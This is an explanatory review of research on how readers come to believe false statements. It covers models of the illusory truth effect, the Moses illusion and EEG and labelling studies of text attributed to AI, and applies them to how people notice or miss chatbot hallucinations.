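The two models differ only on false statements. For true statements they give the same probabilities, because knowledge (K), fluency (F) and a lucky guess (G) all lead to the answer "true". Suppose that K is 0.6, G is 0.4, and F is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones.

| | True statements called true | False statements called true | Difference |
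|---|---|---|---|
| New, either model | 76% | 16% | 60 points |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 81% | 21% | 60 points |
| Repeated, fluency first | 81% | 33% | 48 points |

In the knowledge-first model, repetition makes people call both true and false statements "true" more often, but the gap between the two rates stays the same. In the fluency-first model, repetition narrows the gap because people sometimes accept a false statement that they could have rejected from memory.

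Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not. In *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, Gronau, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the judgements of 39 participants from the second experiment. They calculated that the data were more than 10⁴² times as probable under the fluency-first model as under the knowledge-first model.

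That number is much less decisive than it looks, because it comes from comparing only these two models, and both include the assumption that people know true and false statements equally well. A reader may be sure that the Pacific is the largest ocean but less sure that some other ocean isn't. When Schmidt and Heck dropped the assumption, the knowledge-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data well. Its estimate of K for commonly known facts was 0.68 when the statement was true and only 0.26 when it was false. On this reading, participants accepted repeated falsehoods because they often didn't know that they were false.

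Schmidt and Heck then ran three experiments of their own, with 170, 208 and 240 German speakers. They told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. In the first experiment, among people told that 30% were true, acceptance of statements commonly known to be false rose from 15% when new to 25% when repeated. For obscure falsehoods, it rose from 32% to 42%. Knowledge helped people reject falsehoods, but repetition still raised acceptance by about ten percentage points.

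The fluency-first model fitted all three experiments. The knowledge-first model with equal knowledge did not fit the second and third, but the version with unequal knowledge passed the test that Schmidt and Heck had set in advance. This version did better than the fluency-first model in some analyses of the first two experiments, but the fluency-first model did better in every analysis of the third. In the second and third experiments, the estimate of F for repeated statements was several times higher among people who had heard that most statements were true. It is hard to see why hearing that would make a sentence easier to read, so F probably includes something other than fluency.

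Schmidt and Heck's average percentages for commonly known facts can also be expressed as sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). With repetition, c rose by 0.14 to 0.33 in all six groups of participants, while d′ fell by 0.12 to 0.24 in five groups and rose very slightly in the sixth. Repetition therefore mainly made people less inclined to object, and it probably also made them a little worse at telling true from false.

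### Why uncertain statements gain the most

Repetition usually has its largest effect on statements that people are unsure about. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) shows that this pattern would appear even if repetition gave every statement the same boost, so the pattern doesn't prove that knowledge protects people from the effect when they are more certain. The paper builds on simulations that Fazio, Rand and Pennycook published in 2019.

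Each statement in the model has a plausibility, p. When someone judges the statement, the impression it makes varies around p in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the person says "true" if the impression exceeds a cut-off of 0.5. For a new statement, the probability of "true" is

Φ((p − 0.5) / 0.5)

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion, the reverse of the z used for d′. Repetition adds a fixed amount, f, to the plausibility, so the probability for a repeated statement is

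Φ((p + f − 0.5) / 0.5)

With f at 0.1, the model gives these results:

| Plausibility (p) | "True" when new | "True" when repeated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 points |
| 0 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 points |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| 1 | 84.1% | 88.5% | 4.4 points |
| 1.5 | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 points |

The boost is the same in every row, but the gain is largest in the middle. When p is 0.5, many impressions fall just short of the cut-off, and a small boost lifts them above it. When a statement is absurd, nearly all impressions fall so far below the cut-off that the same boost rarely changes the answer.

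Aktepe and Heck compared this constant boost with three alternatives, in which the boost grows with plausibility, grows with implausibility, or is greatest for moderately plausible statements. They fitted all four versions to data from two earlier experiments. If the four were equally likely beforehand, the constant boost had a probability of 0.982 given the data from the first experiment and 0.996 given the data from the second. The estimated boost would raise acceptance of a statement from 50% to about 55% in the first experiment and 63% in the second.

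These probabilities depend partly on what the researchers assume about f before seeing the data. Aktepe and Heck had adjusted their assumptions so that all four versions implied about the same average effect. When they used one assumption for every version, the constant boost was no longer clearly more probable than the version with the greatest boost at middling plausibility, though only in the first set of data. Whether the boost is constant also depends on using the bell curve to link plausibility to answers. With a different curve, the same data would show a boost that varies with plausibility, and no experiment can establish which curve is right. Whichever curve is used, the share of people answering "true" changed most for uncertain statements in both experiments.

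Many hallucinations are probably uncertain statements in this sense. Few readers have any idea what Adam Kalai's dissertation was called, so a small influence in favour of a made-up title could change many answers. That influence might be repetition or something else, such as an explanation. However, the model was fitted only to repetition, so applying it to other influences is again an inference.

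### Judging truth at the first reading

The illusory truth effect can disappear if people judge whether statements are true when they first see them. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with claims about products from invented brands. Some claims were labelled as advertising, others as the results of scientific studies, and the rest had no label. In the first experiment, 527 people simply read 60 claims, then rated how true those claims and 60 new ones were. They rated the repeated claims as truer, and labelling a claim as advertising rather than science made no significant difference.

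In the second experiment, 519 other people did the same, except that they rated the truth of each claim when they first read it. Afterwards they rated repeated and new claims as about equally true, although the experiment was large enough to detect quite a small difference. They also rated claims that had carried the advertising label slightly lower. Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim sometimes remember their verdict and later use it instead of relying on how easily the claim reads.

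Judging whether a statement is true on first reading it may not protect people from the effect of repetition for long. In an earlier study, Nadarevic and Erdfelder had people do this and found that repetition had no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week. Perhaps people had forgotten their verdicts by then, while the statements still seemed familiar. Bell and colleagues' experiments also can't show that judging truth makes people more accurate, because the brands were invented and participants had no facts to check the claims against. A user who considers whether a chatbot's answer is true might avoid being swayed by it later, but would still need a way to check it.

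### Do people believe first and doubt later?

In Bell and colleagues' first experiment, people who were only reading seem to have accepted the claims without much scrutiny. To explain this kind of acceptance, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert adopted Spinoza's view that understanding an idea already involves believing it. On this view, rejecting the idea is a second step, which takes effort and can fail. The ordinary view, which Gilbert associated with Descartes, is that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it.

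*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested whether people hold an idea neutrally until they have assessed it. Participants read sentences giving the supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone also sounded, and participants had to respond to it at once. This interruption made them more likely to remember false sentences as true, but not true sentences as false. If people held ideas neutrally at first, it should have increased both kinds of error. *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) gave people crime reports in which the false statements appeared in red. When the false statements made the crime sound worse, readers who had to do a second task at the same time recommended longer prison terms.

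One objection to the interruption experiment is that people have no reason to doubt a statement such as "a monishna is a star". In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) repeated the experiment and included statements about which people have firm beliefs, such as "soft soap is edible". People rejected the false ones even when a second task distracted them. The researchers then asked people whether words were spelled correctly. People were slower to answer "yes" when the word made the sentence false, though spelling has nothing to do with truth. Richter and colleagues concluded that readers routinely check text against what they already know, and that this checking, called validation, is fast and takes little effort.

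A second objection is that people sometimes learn little from the word "false", so they have little to remember. If they are told that a monishna is not a star, its meaning remains almost completely open. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements that remain informative when they are false. Someone who is told that a person does not own a television, for instance, learns something about that person. With such statements, interruption no longer made people treat false information as true.

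These results are strong evidence against the claim that people believe everything they understand. Gilbert's finding may still hold when readers know nothing they can check a statement against. Readers of chatbots' answers can be in either position. Someone who remembers the conclave has good reason to hesitate at "Francis" as the name of the current pope, but a reader is much less likely to know anything that would conflict with a made-up dissertation title, as with the meaning of monishna. These parallels are inferences too, since the experiments used short sentences written for the purpose.

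Timothy Levine makes a weaker claim than Gilbert in his truth-default theory, which grew out of research on lying. He argues that people usually accept what others tell them without considering that it might be false, until something gives them a reason to, such as an apparent motive to deceive, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Most statements people hear are honest, so accepting them by default saves effort and is usually right. Hallucinations involve no motive to deceive, so readers have one less reason to doubt them.

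In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Mercier and colleagues argue that people are less trusting than this. If listeners were easy to mislead, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would eventually stop paying attention. Since people still listen to each other, they must have ways of filtering what they hear. Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits with what they already believe. People are generally reluctant to move far towards an adviser's opinion, which is consistent with this view. But a reader may have little basis for judging an AI system's competence or intentions, and a plausible falsehood can fit with what the reader already believes.

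Bell and colleagues think their results fit truth-default theory well, because people who had only read the claims didn't give lower ratings to those labelled as advertising. But this is weak evidence against vigilance. The labels were absent when participants gave their ratings, so they may have noticed the advertising label and then forgotten which claims carried it. In the second experiment, people who rated the claims while the labels were visible did give the advertising lower scores, which suggests that they had some distrust of advertising and used it when the task called for a judgement.

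*Validating the Truth of Propositions* (Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues, 2013), a study of brain responses, reports results consistent with this. Participants read simple sentences that were plainly true or plainly false, then responded to the word "true" or "false" on the screen. In additional trials, one group decided whether a sentence was true, while the other compared sentences with each other. The group that made truth decisions responded faster when the word matched the sentence, for example when "false" followed a false sentence. In that group's EEG recordings, false sentences also produced a more negative voltage than true ones between about 500 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last word. Neither difference appeared in the group that compared sentences.

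Wiswede and colleagues concluded that readers check truth automatically, but only when they are in an evaluating frame of mind. This seems to conflict with Richter and colleagues' spelling experiment, in which nobody had to judge truth. Both could be right if judging spelling already puts people in that frame of mind. If so, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter may check its statements less than someone looking for mistakes, even if both know the same facts.

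## Why do readers miss errors that contradict what they know?

Readers routinely check text against what they know, but they still miss many errors. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's.

Erickson and Mattson used four questions of this kind and warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants still answered 52.3% of the misleading questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the right names. People missed the error most often in the question about Moses, 81% of the time according to *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007). Participants read the questions aloud, so they hadn't skipped the name.

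In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the front and had people judge a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", as true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. The experiment changed both the position of the name and the task, so it can't show which change lowered the rate. A third experiment varied the name. People accepted other biblical figures, such as Abraham, some of the time, but the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon.

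### Checking that people know the answer

To check that participants know the right term, researchers usually ask for it directly afterwards, for example "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" They then discard the misleading questions for which a participant can't supply the right term. In one of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, 200 Americans answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong term, and then a direct question about each. They gave the right term 73.2% of the time. They fell for 54% of the misleading questions overall, and for 52% of those where they could supply the right term, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

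If anything, this check is too strict. Reading the misleading question can make people give the wrong name later, and some people may know that "Moses" is wrong without being able to recall "Noah". Speckmann and Unkelbach also make the second point, but they swap the names in their published article, which reports four experiments on whether people notice such errors. They write that participants might recognise that it was not Noah who took the animals, yet be unable to produce the correct term "Moses".

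### Politeness and forgetting

In conversation, people often let a slip pass and respond to what the speaker meant. Participants may have noticed that "Moses" was wrong, assumed the researcher meant Noah, and answered the intended question. This would explain why people notice the error when the name is Nixon, since nobody could guess whom the speaker had in mind. If so, people should stop correcting the question in their heads when the researcher asks them to report errors, and they should find reporting an error easier than ignoring it.

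Reder and Kusbit tested both predictions in 1991. They told some participants to answer "can't say" to any question with a wrong term, and told others to overlook the error and answer the intended question. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reports that people who answered the intended question were faster and made fewer mistakes, and that those looking for errors still missed about a third of them. Speckmann and Unkelbach made it even easier to object by including an option such as "This question can't be answered in this form" with every question. Participants still chose the illusory answer about half the time, which politeness can't account for.

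Another possibility is that people read the wrong name but fail to retrieve the fact that would show it is wrong. In that case, reminding them of the fact should help. Reder and Kusbit had participants study sentences such as "Noah took two animals of each kind into the ark" before the test. Participants then answered ordinary questions faster and more accurately, but they caught no more errors. This is good evidence against a simple failure of retrieval. However, the sentence also reminds people that the answer is "two", which may make it easier to answer without checking the name.

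### Partial matching

Kamas and colleagues argue that people retrieve the right information but compare it only roughly with the question. They think memory has to work this way because questions rarely repeat the exact wording from which someone learned a fact, just as a friend's face never looks exactly the same twice.

In their model, each word in the question activates related ideas in memory. "Ark" and "animals" activate the story of the flood. "Moses" adds to this activation because he and Noah are both biblical figures, old men with beards, and associated with stories about water. If the total passes a threshold, the person accepts the story as a match and uses it to answer. "Nixon" has no connection to the story. It also takes some of a limited supply of activation from the other words, so the total is more likely to fall short.

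This account predicts that people will miss an error more often when the wrong name is closely related to the right one. In a study by van Oostendorp and de Mul, cited by Bohan, people missed 29% of errors when the names were closely related, such as Moses and Noah, and 16% when they were less closely related, such as Adam and Noah. Because these names also differ in other ways, van Oostendorp and Kok tested the effect of association by changing it. They first taught some people to pair the wrong name with a word from the story, such as "Adam" with "ark". This raised the share of missed errors from 17% to 32% for the less related names, and from 30% to 44% for the closely related ones.

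### Shallow processing

Another account is that readers are more likely to miss a wrong word when it fits the situation well, whether or not it resembles the right word. Barton and Sanford told people about a plane that crashed on the border between France and Spain, and asked, "Where should the survivors be buried?" Only 33% noticed the problem. When the accident was a collision between two cyclists, 80% did. "Survivors" is equally wrong in both stories, but people expect the word in a story about a plane crash.

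Barton and Sanford propose that readers identify the kind of situation a text describes and test each word quickly for its fit. A word that fits may get little further analysis. In another of their experiments, the phrase "surviving dead" made people even less likely to notice the error, with detection falling from 66% to 23%, although the phrase contradicts itself. "Dead" apparently fits a question about burial so well that readers don't stop to combine it with the word before it. (Detection of the plain word "survivors" differed a good deal between experiments, so only comparisons within each one are safe.)

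Psychologists call this kind of reading shallow, or "good-enough", processing. Readers work out only as much of a sentence's meaning as they seem to need, and let their knowledge of the world supply the rest. For example, many people take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that every head injury deserves attention. Taken literally, it means that we should ignore them all, just as "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban all missiles.

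Partial matching and shallow processing are largely compatible explanations. Moses resembles Noah and also fits a biblical scene, so the original question can't distinguish between them. The survivors problem shows that fit with the situation matters. The best evidence that resemblance also matters comes from an experiment in which Kamas and colleagues drew people's attention to particular facts about the wrong name.

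### Emphasis and instructions

If readers check words incompletely, they should catch more errors when the wrong word stands out. Bredart and Modolo found that people rejected 90.8% of false statements such as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". They rejected only 65.9% when the sentence emphasised the animals instead. But Kamas and colleagues point out that the experiment had no matching true statements, so it can't show whether emphasis made people better at telling wrong terms from right ones or just more likely to object.

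Kamas and colleagues included both kinds of question in their experiments. In one, some participants answered the questions and reported errors, while others only looked for errors. In another, the word that might be wrong sometimes appeared in capitals. In a third, each test question followed another question that was unrelated, about something Moses and Noah share ("What religions study the story of Moses?"), or about something that sets Moses apart ("What sea did Moses part?"). The d′ and c values below are calculated from their percentages.

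| Condition | Wrong terms caught | Sound questions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering and looking for errors | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Only looking for errors | 62% | 11% | 1.53 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary print | 48% | 4% | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| Key word in capitals | 62% | 9% | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| After an unrelated question | 47% | 4% | 1.68 | 0.91 |
| After a question on a shared feature | 48% | 4% | 1.70 | 0.90 |
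| After a question on a distinguishing feature | 59% | 3% | 2.11 | 0.83 |

Capitals helped people catch more errors but also led them to reject more than twice as many sound questions. On these figures, the whole gain came from a lower criterion. Kamas and colleagues calculated a different measure for each participant and also found a small gain in sensitivity, which they replicated. Small differences in d′ mean little here because the false-alarm rates are low and rounded to whole percentages. People whose only task was to look for errors also had a lower criterion, with no reliable change in sensitivity. They took longer over each question and still missed 38% of the wrong terms.

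Only the question about a distinguishing feature clearly improved sensitivity, and it left the criterion about the same. This fits partial matching well. Printing the name in capitals draws attention to everything about Moses, including what he shares with Noah, whereas a question about the Red Sea brings to mind something that doesn't belong in the story of the Ark. This is hard to turn into advice for readers, because they would have to suspect the right word before they could ask the right question about it.

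Instructions had a limited effect. Participants knew to look for wrong terms and saw the correct response after every question, but they still missed roughly a quarter or more of the errors in every condition.

### Money and time

People may miss errors because they don't care enough to read closely. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with a total of 613 students. One group earned 30 cents for each correct response and lost 30 cents for each incorrect one, with a maximum gain of €12. A second group gained or lost 15 cents per question, and a third received only the fixed payment of €4. Students lost nothing for answering "don't know".

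Across both experiments, students without incentives gave the illusory answer to 8.9 of the 20 misleading questions on average. Those in the high-incentive group gave it to 7.8, mostly because they answered "don't know" more often. The number of errors students correctly identified hardly changed (8.8 without incentives, 9.1 with high ones), and neither did d′, which works out at 1.06 and 1.12. The money made students more cautious but barely better at seeing what was wrong. Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that the illusion comes more from how memory works than from a lack of effort.

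Payment and feedback had a much larger effect in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, probably because people who decided to check the answers could do the arithmetic themselves. A person who decides to read the question about the Ark more carefully still has no sign that the name is the part to check.

Readers catch somewhat more errors when they have extra time. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had 100 Americans answer each question twice, first within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then with as much time as they liked. The participants correctly rejected 20.4% of the misleading questions at first and 35.9% after reflection. They had caught slightly more than half of that 35.9% on the first try, so catching an error doesn't always require careful thought. Careful thought isn't always enough either, since they were wrong both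 times on 63% of the misleading questions.

Beucler and colleagues also found that people who fell for the illusion were less confident than they were on sound questions, even when they had to answer quickly. People may partly detect the conflict without objecting to it, a possibility that researchers have also explored with EEG. Making people warier seems to help a little. Studies cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach found fewer illusions when the text was harder to read and when the room smelled fishy.

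### Expertise and later memory

Experts fall for the illusion less often in their own field. Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history misleading questions from both subjects, and the students missed fewer errors in the subject they were studying, though they still missed some. Partial matching may explain this. A historian knows more facts that distinguish two similar kings, so a wrong name is more likely to conflict with something the historian knows. But the historian also knows many things the two kings have in common, and may still accept the wrong name after a quick comparison that finds only these.

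Readers can later repeat an error they missed. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which people saw each question with the right name, the wrong name or no name, and later answered a direct question such as "Who took the animals on the Ark?" People gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it earlier, 2.7% if they had seen the right name and 3.3% if they had seen no name. For the questions that most often misled people, the rates were 21.5%, 5.0% and 4.6%. The version of each question that a person saw was random, so prior ignorance can't explain the difference. The test took place only minutes later, and Kamas and colleagues expected the effect to fade.

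In *Memory and the Moses illusion* (2010), Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh likewise found that failing to notice errors harmed people's later memory. They also found that people caught errors more often when errors were more common. If this holds for chatbots, people will miss a larger share of errors as models make fewer.

### A near substitute in an AI answer

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot how penicillin was discovered and receives this answer:

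> Penicillin came into medicine partly by accident. In September 1928, Louis Pasteur returned from holiday to his laboratory at St Mary's Hospital in London and found mould growing in a dish of bacteria. The bacteria nearest the mould had died. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain later led the work that turned penicillin into a drug, and doctors used it to treat wounded soldiers in the Second World War.

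Suppose an AI writes that Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin in 1928. Alexander Fleming made the discovery, and Pasteur had been dead since 1895. Many people who know that Fleming discovered penicillin could still miss the error, because Pasteur was also a famous scientist who studied bacteria. They would be more likely to notice it if the passage named Napoleon, who was not a scientist.

| What the passage implies about the person | Fleming | Pasteur | Napoleon |
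|---|---|---|---|
| Was a scientist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Studied microbes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contributed to medicine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was alive in 1928 | Yes | No | No |
| Worked in London | Yes | No | No |

A reader who compares the name with the passage only roughly may check just the first three rows and accept Pasteur. The same reader would reject Napoleon whichever row they checked first. The rest of the passage is accurate and answers the reader's question, so nothing else prompts a closer look. By analogy with the Red Sea question, asking the reader when Pasteur lived should make the error easier to catch, but asking what he studied should not.

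If the theory applies to text from chatbots, readers will find the errors in it hard to notice, because language models choose words that are likely in their context. They are therefore much more likely to produce a wrong name that fits the context, such as Pasteur, than one that doesn't, such as Napoleon. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result. The experiments used short questions and statements written by researchers, and readers may treat a paragraph from a chatbot differently.

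Readers can also miss a wrong name when it looks or sounds like the right one. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000), Shafto and MacKay asked people about the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke on the moon. People usually accepted the question, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. Readers might make the same mistake if a chatbot attached the wrong first name to a real researcher's surname.

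Dates and doses probably follow a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker because most of the experiments replaced names and other nouns. A reader who remembers only that penicillin was discovered between the two world wars would accept 1938 and reject 1628. Someone who vaguely remembers that adults can take a few grams of paracetamol a day might accept a limit of 6 grams, when the usual limit is 4, but would surely reject 600.

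## Does knowing that a machine wrote the text make readers more alert?

People who ask a chatbot a question know that a machine wrote the answer, but researchers disagree about how this affects their reading. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are more accurate, systematic and impartial than humans. Readers who use this shortcut would check a chatbot's answer less carefully than a person's. Research on "algorithm aversion" suggests the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and newspapers have reported on chatbots' mistakes for years. Many readers may therefore expect hallucinations and read suspiciously.

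The machine heuristic would raise a reader's criterion and suspicion would lower it, but neither would necessarily change sensitivity.

Some researchers think that people usually pay no attention to whether a machine or a person wrote a text until something in it surprises them, and that their beliefs about machines affect their reading only then. If so, any effect of authorship should appear in how readers respond to errors.

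### Brain responses to nonsense

In *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM*, Rao, Wu and Cai recorded the EEG of Mandarin speakers while they read sentences such as "Xiaoling set the moon and went to bed" (the sensible version has "clock" instead of "moon"). Half of the participants believed that a large language model (LLM) had produced the sentences. To make this convincing, the researchers first had them chat with GPT-4 for about three minutes. The other half believed that the sentences came from earlier participants. Both groups read the same material, which the researchers had written. Each person saw 40 nonsensical and 40 sensible test sentences among 80 others, one phrase at a time, and pressed a key to say whether each sentence made sense.

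The analysis covered 58 people, 29 in each group. The table gives the difference in voltage between nonsensical and sensible phrases, in millionths of a volt.

| Supposed author | N400 effect (300–500 ms) | P600 effect (600–800 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −1.13 | 0.94 |
| LLM | −0.57 | 1.75 |

When readers believed that an LLM had written the nonsense, their N400 was about half as large and their P600 nearly twice as large. Rao and colleagues think that "moon" surprised these readers less because people expect LLMs to make errors of meaning, but that the readers then worked harder to make sense of the sentence. The researchers hadn't expected the difference in the P600.

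The results don't show that either group was better at catching errors. Participants gave the wrong answer on only about 4% of trials, which left almost no room for beliefs about the author to make a difference, and Rao and colleagues don't report error rates for each group. They also removed the wrong answers before analysing the EEG, so the brain responses to nonsense come only from sentences that readers correctly rejected.

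The published statistics probably make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. The analysis included a measurement from each of 75 electrodes on every trial, although neighbouring electrodes record much of the same activity. It also did not account for some people responding more strongly to nonsense than others, which matters when each group has only 29 people. The smaller N400 and larger P600 may also be partly the same effect. The two have opposite signs, and an electrode records only their sum. If the large P600 in the LLM group began before 500 milliseconds, it would have cancelled some of the N400.

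Rao and colleagues ran a second experiment on grammar, with 56 other people in the analysis. They used errors such as "Tomorrow Xiaoming ate a hamburger", where a particle that marks past experience clashes with "tomorrow". The P600 effect was 0.87 when readers believed that an LLM had written the sentences and only 0.04 when they believed that a person had. The researchers suggest that readers expect nearly perfect grammar from an LLM and are more forgiving of people. This time the analysis allowed for differences in how strongly people respond, and the contrast between the groups was only marginally significant. An earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies from an LLM versus human interlocutor* (2024), had reported it as significant. Readers who believed that a person had written the sentences showed almost no P600, which is also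 odd because two earlier studies had found one for the same kind of error. Participants misjudged about 10% of the sentences, and the researchers again left these out of the EEG analysis.

After each experiment, participants rated how closely an LLM's knowledge resembles a human's. In the LLM group of the first experiment, those who saw a closer resemblance had a larger N400 and a smaller P600 after nonsense, so their responses looked more like those of the human group. Their ratings did not predict responses to grammatical errors. This fits the idea that people form separate expectations about what an LLM knows and how well it writes. But they gave these ratings after reading about 80 nonsensical sentences they thought an LLM had produced, which may well have affected their view of its knowledge.

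### Weaker prediction or better detection

*Who Wrote the Story?* (Chládková, Svoboda and Filip, 2026), a conference abstract, also reports a smaller N400 for text that people believed to be AI-written, this time in Czech. In the experiment, 38 people silently read two stories resembling fairy tales. The researchers told them that AI had generated one story and a human had written the other, although people had written both. A quarter of the sentences ended with a word that made no sense, and these words produced a smaller N400 in the story with the AI label. Every participant read a story under each label, so, unlike in the Mandarin experiments, chance differences between two groups of people can't explain the result.

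Chládková and colleagues conclude that readers predict upcoming words less strongly when they think AI wrote the text. A reader who expects "clock" will react more to "moon" than a reader who expects nothing in particular. On this account, the smaller N400 reflects weaker expectations and isn't evidence that readers were better at detecting errors. They may have been paying less attention. Readers who predict less might also look more carefully at the words, but the abstract reports no test of whether participants noticed the errors.

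The Mandarin data don't fit this explanation very well. If readers in the LLM group had predicted less in general, they should also have expected the sensible words less, and the voltage after those words should have been more negative than in the other group. But the voltage was almost identical in the two groups (0.22 and 0.23). This is more consistent with readers making allowance for nonsense from an LLM, though comparing the voltages of different people is a rough test.

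Readers seem more willing to regard a strange remark as a mistake if it comes from a machine. In *When AI companions become witty* (2025), Rao, Wu and Cai had people read short dialogues in which one speaker says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and the other replies "You eat so healthily!" Participants believed the second speaker was either a person or an AI companion. They later said whether each reply fitted the conversation and, if not, why. They attributed 40% of the mismatches to the speaker not understanding when they believed the speaker was an AI, and 16% when they believed it was a person. They more often took the person to be ironic.

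In this experiment, which analysed data from 59 people, the P600 was smaller for the AI's ironic remarks than for the person's (0.34 against 0.78). For nonsensical sentences, it had been larger when people believed an LLM had written them. Rao and colleagues' explanation is that readers spend less effort looking for a hidden meaning in an AI's remark. That is plausible, but it means that a larger P600 doesn't necessarily mean a more alert reader.

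### Plausible falsehoods

Hallucinations are usually plausible, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, whereas "set the moon" is absurd enough to notice without being suspicious. To notice that Pasteur has replaced Fleming in a passage about penicillin, readers have to compare the name closely with what they remember, and readers who distrust the author still don't know which word to check. Kamas and colleagues found that people whose only task was to look for wrong terms objected more readily but were not reliably more sensitive to errors. Knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes could easily have the same effect.

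One experiment tested the effect of supposed authorship using ordinary true and false statements. Filimonova, Cowan and colleagues (2026) had 29 people read Spanish sentences, and reported preliminary results in a conference abstract, *Does the brain similarly process information from an AI vs. a human*. Before each sentence, an icon indicated whether a human or an AI had produced it. Some sentences were true ("The colour of the tongue of a dog is pink"), some were false (the dog's tongue is black), and some concerned things most people don't know (a giraffe's tongue is black). Participants then judged how true each sentence was.

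False statements produced a larger N400 than true ones and a larger P600 than unfamiliar ones. The supposed author made no significant difference to either effect or to the truth ratings, although a sample of 29 people is too small to rule out a modest one. This may be the most relevant EEG result for error detection, because the statements are much closer to hallucinations than "set the moon" is. Unfamiliar statements also raised the N400, which is another reason not to treat it as a sign that the reader has found a falsehood.

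The AI icon increased the N400 at the beginning of these sentences. Filimonova and colleagues suggest that readers had more difficulty processing meaning at that point. The increase can't have been a response to an error, because the readers had not yet come to anything true or false.

Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) studied this question without EEG in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*. They gave each of 99 Polish students one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. One was accurate, one made unsupported claims (exercise "detoxifies the brain"), and one was entirely made up (electromagnetic fields from the muscles realign nerve pathways). The students rated the dialogue's credibility from 1 to 7, and the averages were 5.30 for the accurate dialogue, 3.73 for the unsupported one and 3.36 for the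 made-up one. They then said who they thought had created the dialogue.

About 62% of the students recognised that AI was involved. They gave the dialogue an average credibility rating of 4.11, compared with 4.18 among students who thought two people were talking and 4.10 among those who weren't sure. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that recognising AI text does little to protect people from misinformation. Their data support only a weaker claim, because the students worked out the authorship for themselves after they had rated the dialogue, and many may not have thought about it while reading. The study can't show how they would have responded if someone had told them at the start that AI was involved.

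Intellectual humility was a better predictor, which the researchers measured with items such as "My views about health could be just as wrong as anyone else's". Humbler students gave the two misleading dialogues lower ratings (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility was unrelated to ratings of the accurate one (−0.04). If this holds up, humble readers are better at telling good information from bad, not just more suspicious in general. However, only 33 students read each dialogue, and the difference between the strongest and weakest of these correlations was not statistically significant. A test that combined the two misleading dialogues did find a significant difference from the accurate one, but Rządeczka and colleagues call the result suggestive.

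### Labels and trust

The European Union and China have adopted rules that require labels on some AI-generated content. If labels help readers detect errors, they should lower belief in false statements more than in true ones. Many of the experiments can't test this because they used only true statements or only false ones.

Labeling a text as AI-written can make people trust it less. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in general. It had a smaller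 effect on participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, perhaps because AI-written news then seemed less strange. Wang and colleagues collected their data in mid-2024, when only 7% of people in Britain used ChatGPT every week, so the effect may have changed since.

In the United States, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found no such loss of trust (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Their 1,601 participants read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not change how accurate they judged the argument to be or how far it moved their opinions. The word "expert" may explain part of the difference from the British result,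 since readers may well consider an "expert AI model" more reliable than "ChatGPT".

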